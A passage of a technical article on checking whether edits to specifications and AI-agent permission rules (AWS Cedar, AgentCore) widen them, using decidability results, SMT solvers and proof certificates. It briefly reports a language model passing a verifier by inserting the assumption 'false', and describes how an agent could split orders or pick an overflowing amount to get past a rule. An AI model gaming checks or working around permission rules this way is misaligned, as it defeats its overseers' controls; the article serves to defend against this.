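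How hard a comparison is to decide depends heavily on its quantifiers. Without any, finding a witness is about as hard as for propositional logic. Hiding a symbol, as in a comparison "from outside", adds a quantifier. For example, if each version has a hidden counter, a case is a witness to a widening if the proposed version allows it for *some* counter value and the approved version forbids it for *all* counter values. Haase and colleagues note that formulas with one such switch between "some" and "all" are complete for NEXP, the problems that take exponential time even for a machine that can guess the right witness.

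Haase and colleagues also found a faster way to remove a whole group of "there is" variables. It takes exponential time, while all earlier methods took doubly exponential time, which grows like 2^(2^n). For n = 10, that is a number with 309 digits. Researchers had wrongly claimed that nothing faster was possible. For the full language, *Bounds on the Automata Size for Presburger Arithmetic* cites a proof by Fischer and Rabin that every method needs at least doubly exponential time on some formulas.

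Electrical power is voltage times current, so a rule about power multiplies two variables, which linear arithmetic can't express. When variables are whole numbers, multiplying them can make equivalence undecidable. For a polynomial P, the specification "P(z₁, …, zₖ) ≠ 0" is equivalent to one that allows everything exactly if the equation P = 0 has no whole-number solution. David Hilbert asked in 1900 for a method of deciding whether such equations have solutions, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that there is none. Sun (2026) proves in *Ten Unknowns for Hilbert's Tenth Problem over the Integers* that ten unknowns are enough to make the question undecidable, improving on the previous record of eleven.

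*Diophantine Equations over ℤ* (2025), which used a proof assistant to check a version of the eleven-unknown result, notes that equations of degree two are decidable however many unknowns they have. A single limit on voltage times current therefore does not by itself make a comparison undecidable. But a specification that joins several products with "and" can express any polynomial equation, because it can give each intermediate product its own name.

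Formulas about real numbers are easier to decide than formulas about whole numbers. Alfred Tarski showed how to remove quantifiers from formulas that add, multiply and compare reals. For example, "there is a real x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² ≥ 4c. Even so, *ACL2 Proofs of Nonlinear Inequalities with Imandra* (2023) calls the full theory "fundamentally infeasible". The standard method takes doubly exponential time, though formulas with only "there is" quantifiers need at most exponential time. According to *Tarski's influence on computer science*, every method takes at least exponential time on some sentences.

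As a shortcut, reviewers can compare two versions of a whole-number specification without quantifiers over the real numbers. If the versions agree for all real numbers, they also agree for all whole numbers. They may still agree for all whole numbers if the check finds a difference at a fractional value, such as 45.5 degrees, so that result doesn't settle the question.

### How the relation can decide the matter

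Timed automata are a common way to specify deadlines. A timed automaton has a finite set of locations, steps between them, and clocks that all run at the same speed. A step may require a clock to be within certain bounds, and may reset clocks to zero. The automaton's *language* is the set of timed traces it can produce, each listing actions and their times. Lieb, Lochau and colleagues (2024), in *Checking Timed Bisimilarity with Virtual Clocks*, report that language equivalence is undecidable for timed automata, but that timed bisimilarity, which requires each automaton to match every action and delay of the other, is decidable.

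The difference comes from clock resets, which a trace doesn't show. In one example, two automata each perform a, wait one time unit, perform b and wait three more. The second automaton resets a clock at b, so the clock reads 3 instead of 4, and only the first automaton can perform c. The reset has no visible effect for three time units, and in other automata the delay can be arbitrarily long. When comparing languages, we can choose a matching run after seeing the whole trace. Bisimilarity requires each step to be matched as it occurs, so a program can check it state by state.

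Kārlis Čerāns first proved decidability by grouping the infinitely many clock readings into finitely many *regions*. Readings in the same region satisfy the same bounds and reach the next whole numbers in the same order. The number of regions grows like |C|!·k^|C|, where |C| is the number of clocks and k is the largest time bound. For three clocks and a bound of 60, that expression is about 1.3 million. Lieb and colleagues built a tool whose representation is smaller on average.

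Bisimilar automata have the same language, so the bisimilarity check is sound for a reviewer who cares only about traces. It isn't complete, because automata that fail it may still have the same language.

Bisimilarity is also easier to decide than language equivalence in models without clocks. Poças, Silva and Vasconcelos (2024), in *Simple grammar bisimilarity, with an application to session type equivalence*, summarise the results for finite automata, which are transition systems with finitely many states, some marked as accepting. If an automaton may have several steps with the same label from one state, comparing languages is PSPACE-complete, but checking bisimilarity takes polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the automaton's size. For context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as brackets within brackets, language equivalence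 is undecidable but bisimilarity is decidable.

A stricter relation doesn't always make the comparison decidable. In a Petri net, *places* hold tokens, and each transition removes tokens from some places and adds tokens to others. The tokens could stand for charged batteries in a warehouse of unlimited size. Esparza and Nielsen (2024), in *Decidability Issues for Petri Nets*, report that trace equivalence and bisimilarity are both undecidable if several transitions can share a label. Petr Jančar's proofs follow the same plan as the comparison of versions A and B. Jančar starts with a simple computer whose memory consists of counters and constructs two nets that are equivalent exactly if the computer never halts.

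A probabilistic automaton gives each sequence of inputs a probability, for instance that of the battery overheating. Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues (2011) explain in *On the Complexity of the Equivalence Problem for Probabilistic Automata* that a program can decide in polynomial time whether two automata are equivalent, meaning that they give every sequence the same probability. But the one-sided question, whether one automaton ever gives a higher probability than the other, is undecidable. Answering the one-sided question in both directions always settles equivalence, but this example shows that a program that decides equivalence may not settle the one-sided question.

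Equality can be decided because of linear algebra. Let n be the total number of states in the two automata. Each input sequence produces a list of n numbers, and the difference between the two probabilities is a fixed weighted sum of that list. Once longer sequences produce only linear combinations of earlier lists, they can't reveal a difference that shorter ones don't. So if the probabilities ever differ, they differ on some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs. This argument fails for "never higher", because a combination may have negative weights. Whether an edit ever raises the risk of an accident is therefore undecidable.

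| Specification language | Equivalence decidable? | Cost, or what remains possible | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | yes | coNP-complete | Cook |
| Linear temporal logic | yes | PSPACE-complete | Sistla and Clarke |
| Finite automata, same language | yes | polynomial if each label leads to at most one next state, otherwise PSPACE-complete | Poças and colleagues |
| Context-free grammars, same language | no | polynomial for deterministic ("simple") grammars | Poças and colleagues |
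| First-order logic, all structures | no | a search finds every equivalence | Gödel, Church |
| First-order logic, finite structures | no | a search finds every difference | Trakhtenbrot |
| Linear integer arithmetic | yes | coNP without quantifiers, at least doubly exponential with them | Haase and colleagues; *Bounds on the Automata Size for Presburger Arithmetic* |
| Nonlinear integer arithmetic | no | without quantifiers, a search finds every difference | Sun |
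| Real arithmetic | yes | exponential without quantifiers, doubly exponential by the standard method with them | *ACL2 Proofs of Nonlinear Inequalities with Imandra* |
| Timed automata, same language | no | timed bisimilarity is decidable | Lieb and colleagues |
| Petri nets, same traces | no | decidable if every transition has its own label, or if the net is bounded | Esparza and Nielsen |
| Probabilistic automata, same probabilities | yes | polynomial, but the one-sided question is undecidable | Kiefer and colleagues |

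### Ways to proceed at the limit

One option is to restrict the language until every comparison can be decided, as the designers of some permission languages have done, but this makes the language less expressive. *Subclasses of Presburger Arithmetic and the Weak EXP Hierarchy* (2014) observes that most practical applications of linear integer arithmetic use only the quantifier-free part, because it takes little computation. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) reports that language inclusion for timed automata is decidable with one clock but undecidable with two.

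A milder restriction is sometimes enough. *History-deterministic Timed Automata* (2023) shows that a program can check in exponential time whether one timed automaton accepts everything another does, provided that the first is *history-deterministic*, meaning that each of its choices can be settled using only what has happened so far. In a check for widenings, the approved version is the one that must be history-deterministic. Every proposed version that passes becomes the approved version for the next edit, so the team has to keep all versions history-deterministic.

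Some restrictions make a comparison decidable but not practical. A deterministic pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack for memory and at most one possible next step at any point. Géraud Sénizergues proved that equivalence of these automata is decidable, but *Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars* (2018) describes the problem's complexity as "far from clear". The best known upper bound is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the input. Bounded Petri nets can reach only finitely many arrangements of tokens, yet Esparza and Nielsen report that deciding whether two of them reach the same arrangements can take time that grows like the Ackermann function, which eventually outgrows such towers.

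A team that needs the richer language can instead check every case up to some size. This can miss differences beyond the bound unless there is a proof that none exist. For two probabilistic automata with 20 and 30 states, checking sequences of up to 49 inputs is enough. Sun gives a similar bound for equations with one unknown, where the absolute value of any whole-number solution is at most the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients except the leading one. For 2z³ − 7z + 5 = 0 the bound is 12, so checking 25 candidates is enough to decide whether there is a whole-number solution, and z = 1 is one. Without such a proof, a bound gives little protection against an editor who knows it. If the check covers the first million inputs, the editor can choose an M that halts just after a million steps.

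The team can also require whoever proposes an edit to supply a proof. The reviewer's program then only has to check the proof, which is decidable even where finding one isn't. For a safety rule, the proof should show that the proposed version implies the approved one. The reviewer will turn away some harmless edits, because nobody has found a proof or because the proof system contains none. Some decision methods produce no proof that an independent program could check. *ACL2 Proofs of Nonlinear Inequalities with Imandra* reported in 2023 that nobody had extracted such a proof from the standard method for real arithmetic.

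The remaining option is to run the available searches for a fixed time and accept an inconclusive verdict if they find neither a witness nor a proof. Methods based on rewriting also need a time limit, since equality saturation may keep producing new expressions forever. With a limit, the check remains sound but is no longer complete, and somebody has to decide beforehand what happens to an inconclusive edit. If it takes effect anyway, an editor can get a widening accepted by making it hard to analyse. If the approved version stays in force, the edit is delayed, which may be dangerous when it was meant to repair a fault in the specification.

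## Using a solver to find a case where two versions differ

If both versions use a language that a solver can handle, a program can search directly for a case where they differ. The usual tool is a *satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver*, which looks for values that make a formula true. The formula can involve numbers, strings, sets and other types of data. The solver returns "sat" and the values if it finds them, "unsat" if it proves that none exist, and "unknown" if it stops without establishing either. A run that reaches its time limit also counts as "unknown".

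### Two queries and how to read them

1. Translate the approved version into a formula P and the proposed version into a formula Q, over the same inputs. If only one version mentions the time of day, the time of day is still an input to the comparison.
2. Write the background constraints as a formula T, for example that an order quantity is a whole number. Run the solver on T alone, which should give "sat".
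3. Run the *widening query*, T ∧ Q ∧ ¬P. Any values it returns are a witness.
4. Run the *narrowing query*, T ∧ P ∧ ¬Q, for the other direction.
5. If a query returns values, feed them to the program that will enforce the specification, once under each version. The two decisions should differ.
6. Read the two results together.

| | Narrowing query: unsat | Narrowing query: sat | Narrowing query: unknown |
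|---|---|---|---|
| **Widening query: unsat** | equivalent | narrower | equivalent or narrower |
| **Widening query: sat** | wider | incomparable | wider or incomparable |
| **Widening query: unknown** | equivalent or wider | narrower or incomparable | inconclusive |

If only widenings matter, anything in the top row passes, even if the narrowing query timed out. A single query for any disagreement, T ∧ ¬(P ↔ Q), would also show whether the two versions are equivalent, but if it returned "unknown", the reviewer would learn nothing.

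Step 2 guards against a contradictory T, which would make every pair of versions appear equivalent. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, cites a project in which a language model learned to get its code past a program verifier by inserting the assumption "false". Anyone who can edit the background constraints could make different versions of a specification appear equivalent in the same way.

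### A discount rule that looks stricter

The May 2026 AWS blog post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes an edit to a rule for an AI agent in an online shop. (Cedar is a language for permission rules from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business.) The approved version lets the agent apply a bulk discount to orders of at least 50 units, unless the order includes a limited edition. The edited version blocks the discount on such orders only if the order includes a limited edition *and* the quantity is above 200.

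Write q for the quantity and L for "the order includes a limited edition". The two versions are

P: q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬L

Q: q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200)

and the widening query is

q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200) ∧ ¬(q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬L)

The last part requires that q is below 50 or L is true. Since q is at least 50, L has to be true. The middle part then requires that q is at most 200, which leaves

L ∧ 50 ≤ q ≤ 200

AWS gives an order of 73 limited-edition units as a witness. The approved version blocks the discount on this order, and the proposed version allows it. The two versions differ in the same way for all 151 quantities from 50 to 200.

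The narrowing query is

q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬L ∧ (q < 50 ∨ (L ∧ q > 200))

Neither option in the bracket can hold, because q < 50 contradicts q ≥ 50 and L contradicts ¬L. The query therefore has no solution, so the proposed version is strictly wider. AWS's analysis tool labels the discount rule "More permissive" and an unchanged refund rule in the same file "Equivalent".

The edit widens the rule, though it looks stricter, because the condition it adds limits an exception. Adding "and the alarm works" did the same for the battery.

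The solver could have returned any of the 151 quantities, so 73 alone doesn't reveal the range. A reviewer can find the range by adding constraints and rerunning the query. The solver returns "unsat" when "q > 200" is added and "sat" when "q = 200" is added instead, so 200 is the upper limit.

Both versions evaluate each order separately. AWS notes that the language model sets the order quantity in its tool call, so an agent could get the discount on 300 limited-edition units by placing two orders of 150. The proposed version blocks the single order of 300 but allows the two smaller ones. A solver that compares single orders will report that an order of 150 is newly allowed, but someone still has to notice that the agent can repeat it.

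### How an SMT solver works

Most SMT solvers combine a search over truth values with separate procedures for numbers, strings, sets and other kinds of data. Barrett and Tinelli, in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, call this the lazy approach. For the discount rule, the solver first replaces each basic statement with a letter, such as A for "q ≥ 50" and B for "q > 200". L is already a letter here, but it stands for a statement about a set, that the order's product types include "limited_edition". The widening query becomes

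A ∧ ¬(L ∧ B) ∧ ¬(A ∧ ¬L)

A *SAT solver*, which handles only true-or-false variables, looks for truth values that satisfy this formula. A must be true, which forces L to be true, which forces B to be false. The arithmetic procedure then looks for a number that is at least 50 and not above 200, and the set procedure looks for a set that contains "limited_edition". Both find one, so the solver returns "sat" with a quantity and a set of product types.

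Sometimes the truth values fit together but the numbers don't. Suppose a later edit changes "above 200" to "at least 201", and write C for "q ≥ 201". The new widening query is

A ∧ ¬(L ∧ C) ∧ ¬(A ∧ ¬(L ∧ B))

The SAT solver finds one solution, with A, L and B true and C false. The arithmetic procedure rejects it, because no whole number is above 200 and below 201, and returns the reason as a new clause, ¬B ∨ C. With this clause added, no solution is left, so the answer is "unsat". The narrowing query is also unsatisfiable, so the two versions are equivalent.

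For larger formulas, the SAT solver has to guess. It picks a truth value for a variable, works out what follows, and repeats this until it finds a solution or a contradiction. When it finds a contradiction, it derives a clause that rules out the combination of guesses responsible. A simpler method, mentioned in lecture slides from the University of Iowa, is to expand the formula into a list of alternatives and test each one with the procedures for numbers and sets, but the list can grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

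Each procedure has to handle only a list of statements joined by "and". Checking permission rules often requires a procedure for strings. For example, slides from Stanford University translate a rule about files in Amazon's storage service into a formula that requires, among other things, that a name begin with "cs240/Exam". According to the same slides, no solver could handle about 3,100 test formulas on fixed-length binary numbers in 2010. By around 2017, solvers could handle all but 200 of these, and solved most in under a second.

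### Comparing rules about whole runs

Some rules concern the order of events, so a witness has to be a run. Suppose an AI agent can spend money and a person can approve the spending. Write s for "the agent spends" and a for "the person approves". The approved version requires approval at the next step after every spend, and the proposed version requires approval at some point:

P: G(s → X a)

Q: G(s → F a)

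In linear temporal logic, G means "at every step", X "at the next step" and F "now or at some later step".

A solver for single cases can't search infinite runs, but automata can represent them. *Automated Channel Fault Analysis with Tofu* (2026) states Vardi and Wolper's result that every formula of linear temporal logic has a *Büchi automaton* that accepts exactly the infinite runs satisfying the formula. The automaton has finitely many states, some of them marked as accepting, and it accepts a run if it can pass through accepting states infinitely often while reading it.

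For the widening query, a program builds one automaton for Q and one for ¬P, then combines them into a *product* in which both read the same run. The product accepts exactly the runs that the proposed version allows and the approved version forbids. The program finds such a run by looking for a reachable loop that passes through accepting states of both automata. This search always ends because there are finitely many pairs of states.

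In this example, the automaton for ¬P picks one spend and checks that no approval follows at the next step. The automaton for Q keeps track of whether the agent still needs an approval. They can read the following run like this:

| Step | Event | Automaton for ¬P | Automaton for Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spend | picks this spend | approval outstanding |
| 2 | nothing | violation found (accepting) | approval outstanding |
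| 3 | approval | violation found (accepting) | nothing outstanding (accepting) |
| 4 and later | nothing | violation found (accepting) | nothing outstanding (accepting) |

From step 4 on, the product stays in a loop where both automata accept, so the run "spend, nothing, approval, then nothing forever" is a witness that the two versions differ. Approval at the next step is also approval at some point, so the product for the narrowing query accepts no run, and the edit is a widening.

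The change widens the specification more than the wording suggests. A monitor can report a breach of the approved version one step after the spend, but it can never report a breach of the proposed version, because the approval might still come. Also under the proposed version, a single late approval can cover a hundred earlier spends.

The software library Spot does the whole comparison in one command. Spot's *Testing the equivalence of two formulas* uses the pair "(a U b) U a" and "b U a", where "b U a" means that b holds at every step until a step where a holds. The formulas are equivalent because, at any step where a is false, "a U b" can be true only if b is true, so both formulas require b to hold until a does.

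The comparison must also use the kind of run the specification is meant to describe, finite or infinite. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses a version of the logic for finite runs. On infinite runs, the rules "the agent reports again and again" (G F r) and "from some point on, the agent reports at every step" (F G r) differ, since an agent that reports at every other step satisfies only the first. On any finite run with at least one step, both rules just require a report at the last step. Checking only these finite runs would therefore miss the difference between the rules for an agent that runs indefinitely.

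A witness run is useful to people who can't read the formulas. Roy and Huang built a program that learns a specification by finding a run on which two candidate formulas disagree and asking whether that run is acceptable. In their example, a robot has to deliver each object before picking up another. One candidate only required a delivery at some point after each pickup. The run "pickup, pickup, deliver" satisfies this candidate but breaks the actual rule, and anyone who knows the robot's job can say whether the run is acceptable. With a simulated user, the program identified all 36 target formulas when it compared every remaining candidate, and needed fewer than seven questions on average beyond ten initial examples. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) also builds automata for the disagreements between candidate formulas, and draws several witness runs from each to capture more of the difference than one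 run would.

### When the result is missing or wrong

Quantifiers are a common reason for an "unknown". A rule such as "every item in the order is in stock" covers orders of any length, so the solver can't check each item in turn. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, explains that solvers try particular instances of such a formula, using heuristics that can miss the instance a proof needs. The choice of instances depends on the exact form of the query, so renaming a variable or reordering the constraints can turn a success into a timeout. Donaldson cites reports from AWS of this happening in production, where verified code stopped passing after small edits that seemed unrelated. The same instability could make a comparison of two versions inconclusive even when the edit between them is harmless.

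Timeouts also affect queries that are decidable in principle. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models write each specification in two artificial languages, and accepted it only if a solver proved some version in one language equivalent to some version in the other. In 17.6% of the 216 failures, no pair matched and the solver left at least one pair unresolved, mostly because of timeouts. Their method rejected these specifications, which is the safe choice. A script that looks only for the word "sat" in the solver's output would treat a timeout as "no difference found".

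A bounded search can produce a misleading "unsat". To compare rules about runs with an SMT solver, a program can write out a separate copy of the facts for each step (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on) up to some limit. Suppose the proposed version requires approval only for the first 30 spends, and the agent can spend at most once per step. With a limit of 20 steps, no run reaches a 31st spend, so both queries return "unsat". That result is correct for the formulas the solver received, but it looks the same as a proof of equivalence. The verdict should state the limit, for example "no difference in runs of up to 20 steps".

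Checking only small examples still catches many mistakes. Donaldson's group used Alloy, a tool that checks every example up to a chosen size, on the rules of two programming languages for graphics processors. All the problems they found showed up in examples of modest size. After fixing these problems, the group checked much larger examples and found no others, although Donaldson notes that this doesn't rule out further problems.

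Errors in the translation can be harder to notice. If the translator reads "at least" as "above", an edit that changes "above 200" to "at least 200" produces two identical formulas, and the check reports equivalence even though the versions treat an order of 200 units differently. Philipp's team planted 18 faults in a program that reads solver queries. The original tests missed 15 of them, including one that swapped "greater than" with "greater than or equal". If a translation error produces a false witness, step 5 of the procedure exposes it because both versions give the same decision on that case, but a false "unsat" gives the reviewer no case to try. Running both versions on many random inputs and comparing their decisions with the formulas' results is a partial remedy.

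Philipp also found a solver, Sundance, that ignored the commands for opening and closing a temporary set of constraints. Many scripts would use these commands to run the widening query, discard it, and then run the narrowing query. A solver that ignores them would combine the two queries into Q ∧ ¬P ∧ P ∧ ¬Q. This is a contradiction for every pair of versions, so the solver would return "unsat" however much they differed.

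Solvers themselves have bugs too. Philipp gave z3, one of the most widely used SMT solvers, the following constraints on a set B:

B ⊆ {0, 1, 2, 3}, 0 ∈ B, |B ∪ B| = 4

The set {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies all three, but z3 returned "unsat" in its default configuration. Philipp reported this and two other z3 problems on 18 November 2026. The maintainers closed all three reports within three days, two of them with a fix.

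Such bugs can persist for years. *Once4All* (2025) tested three solvers with automatically generated formulas and reported 45 bugs, 43 of which developers confirmed. Most were crashes, which can't be mistaken for a result, but four were soundness bugs, where the solver gives a wrong answer. Three of the bugs in z3 had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

Donaldson's group found similar faults in commercial equivalence checkers for hardware, which companies rely on when they approve a chip design. Their tool, Equifuzz, generates complicated designs that are equivalent to very simple ones by construction. A checker that reports a difference is therefore wrong, and its counterexample often contains the wrong value it computed for the complicated design. When the group gave the checker a simple design that outputs this wrong value, the checker often "proved" it equivalent to the complicated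 one. A team could similarly test its own method of comparing specifications on pairs of versions it already knows to be equivalent or different.

### Proofs that another program can check

A "sat" result is easy to confirm, because anyone can evaluate both versions on the witness. To make "unsat" checkable as well, a solver can output a *certificate*, a proof in steps small enough for a simple program to verify. Here is one for the edit from "above 200" to "at least 201":

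| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | part of the query |
| 2 | ¬(L ∧ C) | part of the query |
| 3 | ¬(A ∧ ¬(L ∧ B)) | part of the query |
| 4 | L | lines 1 and 3 |
| 5 | B | lines 1 and 3 |
| 6 | ¬C | lines 2 and 4 |
| 7 | ¬B ∨ C | a whole number above 200 is at least 201 |
| 8 | contradiction | lines 5, 6 and 7 |

The checker confirms, without searching, that lines 1 to 3 occur in the query, that line 7 is a correct fact about whole numbers, and that each remaining line follows from the lines it cites. If the solver has a bug, the certificate will contain a step that fails the check.

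Philipp extended z3 to write certificates and had AI agents build checkers for them, along with machine-checked proofs that the checkers accept only correct certificates. The test set came from Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs by sending queries to z3. The checkers confirmed all 3,726 queries from 20 code packages in 1,345 seconds, slightly less than the 1,405 seconds Verus originally needed. But all the packages came from Philipp's own project, so the perfect score doesn't predict how the checkers would do on other code.

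The discount rule contains strings and finite sets, which the checkers don't accept in queries. A translator can avoid both by replacing "the product types include limited_edition" with the letter L, as in the certificate above. The replacement is harmless here because neither version uses the product types in any other way. The certificate doesn't establish that, so anyone relying on it must also trust the translator.

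Other solvers have gaps as well. *crush* (He, Zhang and Gupta, 2026) connects the solver cvc5 to the proof assistant Lean, whose small core program checks every step of a proof. The tool proved 709 of 754 test statements when it trusted the solver and 693 when Lean had to check a proof. It would have proved far fewer using certificates alone. In 431 of the 503 cases where the team analysed this step, cvc5 reported "unsat" but could not produce a certificate, for example because the statement involved arrays. The tool usually got round this by having Lean's own search methods find a new proof from the assumptions cvc5 had used.

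Certificate checkers can also be wrong. Philipp found three that accepted "proofs" that a formula had no solution when it did have one. One of them read the number −010 as −8, because some programming languages treat numbers with a leading zero as base eight. Another accepted a final contradiction with no reasons given.

A correct certificate shows only that the query it refers to has no solution. When Sundance merged separate queries, its proof of the merged problem was valid, and Philipp's verified checker accepted it. To avoid accepting a proof of the wrong problem, the checker has to read the original query and confirm that every assumption in the certificate comes from that query. If an AI system proposes an edit and supplies the certificate, the reviewer's own software should therefore translate the two versions and build the widening query.

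## Comparing permission rules for AI agents

The discount rule comes from Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service that companies already use to run and limit AI agents. Its permission rules have been generally available since 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). An agent acts by calling tools, such as a function that pays out a refund. AgentCore sends these calls through a gateway, which checks each one against rules written in Cedar and blocks any call that no rule permits.

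Such a set of rules is a specification, but it involves no world model and no proof about the agent. The gateway enforces the rules by blocking forbidden calls, so the agent can immediately do anything that an edit newly permits.

### Checks when rules are written and attached

A Cedar rule either permits or forbids. It says who may (or may not) take which action on which resource, and it can add conditions, for instance on the arguments of the tool call. A request goes through if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. For permit rules p₁, …, pₘ and forbid rules f₁, …, fₙ, the whole set therefore means

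(p₁ ∨ … ∨ pₘ) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ … ∨ fₙ)

Adding a permit rule never narrows this formula, and adding a forbid rule never widens it. Edits to an existing rule are harder to judge, as the discount example showed.

People can write a rule in Cedar themselves or describe it in English and have a language model draft it. AWS first checks the draft against a *schema*, a list of the available tools and their argument types, which AWS generates from the tools' descriptions. It then uses Cedar Analysis, a solver-based toolkit, to look for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. In one of AWS's examples, a refund rule requires a customer to be in the gold tier *and* the platinum tier, where the author meant "or". AWS says this feedback significantly improves the accuracy of the drafts, but gives no figures.

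Another analysis checks all the rules together when someone attaches them to a gateway. It would detect, for example, that a rule forbidding refunds below $500 to gold customers cancels a rule permitting refunds below $100 to the same customers. By default, AgentCore rejects rules with findings like these, but the rule's author can override this with AWS's IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS setting.

None of these checks compares the edited rule with the previous version. The edited discount rule permits some orders, refuses others and conflicts with nothing, so it would pass them. AWS offers version comparison separately, in an open-source command-line tool. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes this tool as a reference implementation for learning and proof-of-concept work. A team that wants to compare versions after every edit has to add that step to its own process.

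The team would also have to compare each rule's enforcement setting, which is separate from its text. AWS lets authors set a rule to "ACTIVE" or to "LOG_ONLY", which records what the rule would do without enforcing it. Switching a forbid rule to "LOG_ONLY" lifts the ban without changing the rule's text.

### A photo-sharing rule split into three

AWS demonstrates the comparison tool on a photo-sharing application. The approved version is a single rule, which lets users view and comment on a photo if they own it, or if it is a PNG or JPEG file and not private. To make this more readable, an engineer splits it into three rules:

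1. Permit owners to view and comment on their photos.
2. Permit anyone to view and comment on PNG and JPEG files.
3. Forbid viewing and commenting on private photos.

Write o for "the user owns the photo", i for "it is a PNG or JPEG file" and r for "it is private". The two versions are

P: o ∨ (i ∧ ¬r)

Q: (o ∨ i) ∧ ¬r

For photos that aren't private, both formulas reduce to o ∨ i, so they can only differ on private ones, where P still allows the owner but Q allows nothing. The widening query is therefore unsatisfiable, and the narrowing query reduces to o ∧ r. Since a forbid rule overrides every permit rule, the new version denies owners access to their own private photos. The comparison tool labels both viewing and commenting "Less Permissive".

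The output AWS shows contains only these labels, without a witness. An engineer who learns only that the new version is too strict might delete the forbid rule, which would open private images to strangers. AWS instead adds "unless the photo is private" to the second rule.

| Request | One rule (approved) | Three rules | Forbid rule deleted | AWS's repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner opens own private photo | allowed | **forbidden** | allowed | allowed |
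| Stranger opens private PNG | forbidden | forbidden | **allowed** | forbidden |
| Stranger opens public PNG | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Comparison with approved version | | narrower | wider | equivalent |

A reviewer who checked only for widenings would have accepted the three-rule version, and users would have found the mistake.

### What Cedar leaves out

The comparison always has a definite result, at least in theory, because Cedar's designers restricted the language. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe the choices involved:

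| Restriction | What it avoids |
|---|---|
| No general loops and no side effects | rules that never finish, or whose result depends on the order of evaluation |
| Every rule must fit a typed schema | values that have no fixed type in the solver's language |
| Multiplication by constants only | products of two variables, which slow solvers down |
| Searches only through sets and a hierarchy of groups | recursive definitions that authors write themselves |

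Rego, a popular alternative to Cedar, lets users define their own recursive rules. It is based on the query language Datalog, and Cutler and colleagues point out that equivalence of Datalog programs is undecidable. Cedar excludes user-defined recursive rules and most text matching.

The translation to a solver still has to reproduce details that authors rarely think about. Whole numbers in Cedar have 64 bits, so a calculation can exceed the range and produce an error. A rule that produces an error doesn't match the request, so a forbid rule with an error no longer blocks the request. Suppose the approved version forbids refunds when "amount > 500" and the proposed version when "2 × amount > 1000". These conditions are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but doubling an amount of 5 × 10¹⁸ overflows in Cedar. The proposed rule then fails to match, and the refund goes through if another rule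 permits it. An AI agent chooses the arguments of its calls, so it could request this amount even though no customer would. Cedar's translation represents numbers with 64 bits and keeps track of errors, so a comparison would find this witness.

Whether two versions of a rule are equivalent can also depend on the schema. Cutler and colleagues took a rule about code repositories that covered a list of actions, including "write" and "triage", and split it into one rule per action. The original also covered any action grouped under a listed one, while the new rules covered only the named actions. The two versions were equivalent because the schema grouped nothing under those actions. After the researchers added one action under "write", the same split narrowed the rule. Across three example applications, checking a split like this took about 45 to 135 milliseconds.

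AWS's command takes two files of rules but only one schema. If somebody adds an action under "write" without changing the rules, everyone with permission to write can now perform that action, but comparing the rules would show no difference. AgentCore generates its schema from the tools' descriptions, so someone outside the team responsible for the rules may make such a change. A careful comparison would pair each version of the rules with its own schema.

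### SymCert's proof that the comparison is right

In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) wrote the translation in Lean and proved it correct there to guard against errors. Torlak works at AWS, but the proofs are public and anyone can run them.

Torlak's main example is a learning platform with one rule, which permits any user to take a level-100 course in the category "CS". The analysis checks whether this rule denies every request. It should find a request that the rule allows.

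The *symbolic compiler* first turns the rule into a formula about an unknown course. The formula requires the course to be in the "CS" category and have a level of 100. The *authorizer* then combines the formulas of all rules according to how Cedar treats permit and forbid.

The solver also needs constraints on the hierarchy. Categories can contain other categories, but a category can't contain itself, even indirectly. Without a constraint that rules this out, the solver would accept the condition "category A is in category B and category B is in category A" and return a solution that no real hierarchy matches. Constraining *all* categories requires a quantifier, which leads to timeouts. Cedar's designers noticed that a rule can refer to only a few members of the hierarchy, which they call its *footprint*. In this example, the footprint is the requested course and the category "CS". Constraining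 only the footprint is enough and requires no quantifiers.

The solver's solution may then be impossible outside the footprint. In Torlak's example, the solver proposes a course called "Lean 101" in the categories "CS" and "All", and also makes "All" contain itself. The last component, the *extractor*, turns this into a real witness in two steps:

1. *Repair.* Keep the solver's values for everything in the footprint, and let everything else belong to no group at all. The rules never look at the groups of anything outside the footprint, so their results don't change.
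2. *Concretisation.* The solver's solution covers infinitely many possible courses and categories. Write out only the finitely many that occur in the rules, the request or the solver's tables.

The result is a request in which Alice takes "Lean 101", and Cedar's own authorization engine can evaluate it. Without this step, nobody could prove the analysis complete, because some reported differences might not correspond to any real request.

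Torlak's proof uses two properties. *Reducibility* means that when every input is known, the compiler outputs the result Cedar would give. *Interpretability* means that compiling a rule and then filling in the solver's values gives the same result as filling in the values first and compiling afterward. Together they show that the formula is correct, because its value under the solver's solution equals the compiler's output for that concrete case (by interpretability), which equals Cedar's decision (by reducibility). Combining the two properties this way takes four lines of Lean. An earlier attempt to prove the result directly, in a different verification language, had reached about 8,000 lines for part of Cedar and was hard to maintain.

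Torlak used these components to build five analyses from an AWS service. They check whether a set of rules denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether one set allows everything that another does, whether two sets are equivalent, and whether two sets never allow the same request. The third analysis can detect widenings by checking whether the approved version allows everything that the proposed version does.

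| | Model: lines | Model: person-hours | Proof: lines | Proof: person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
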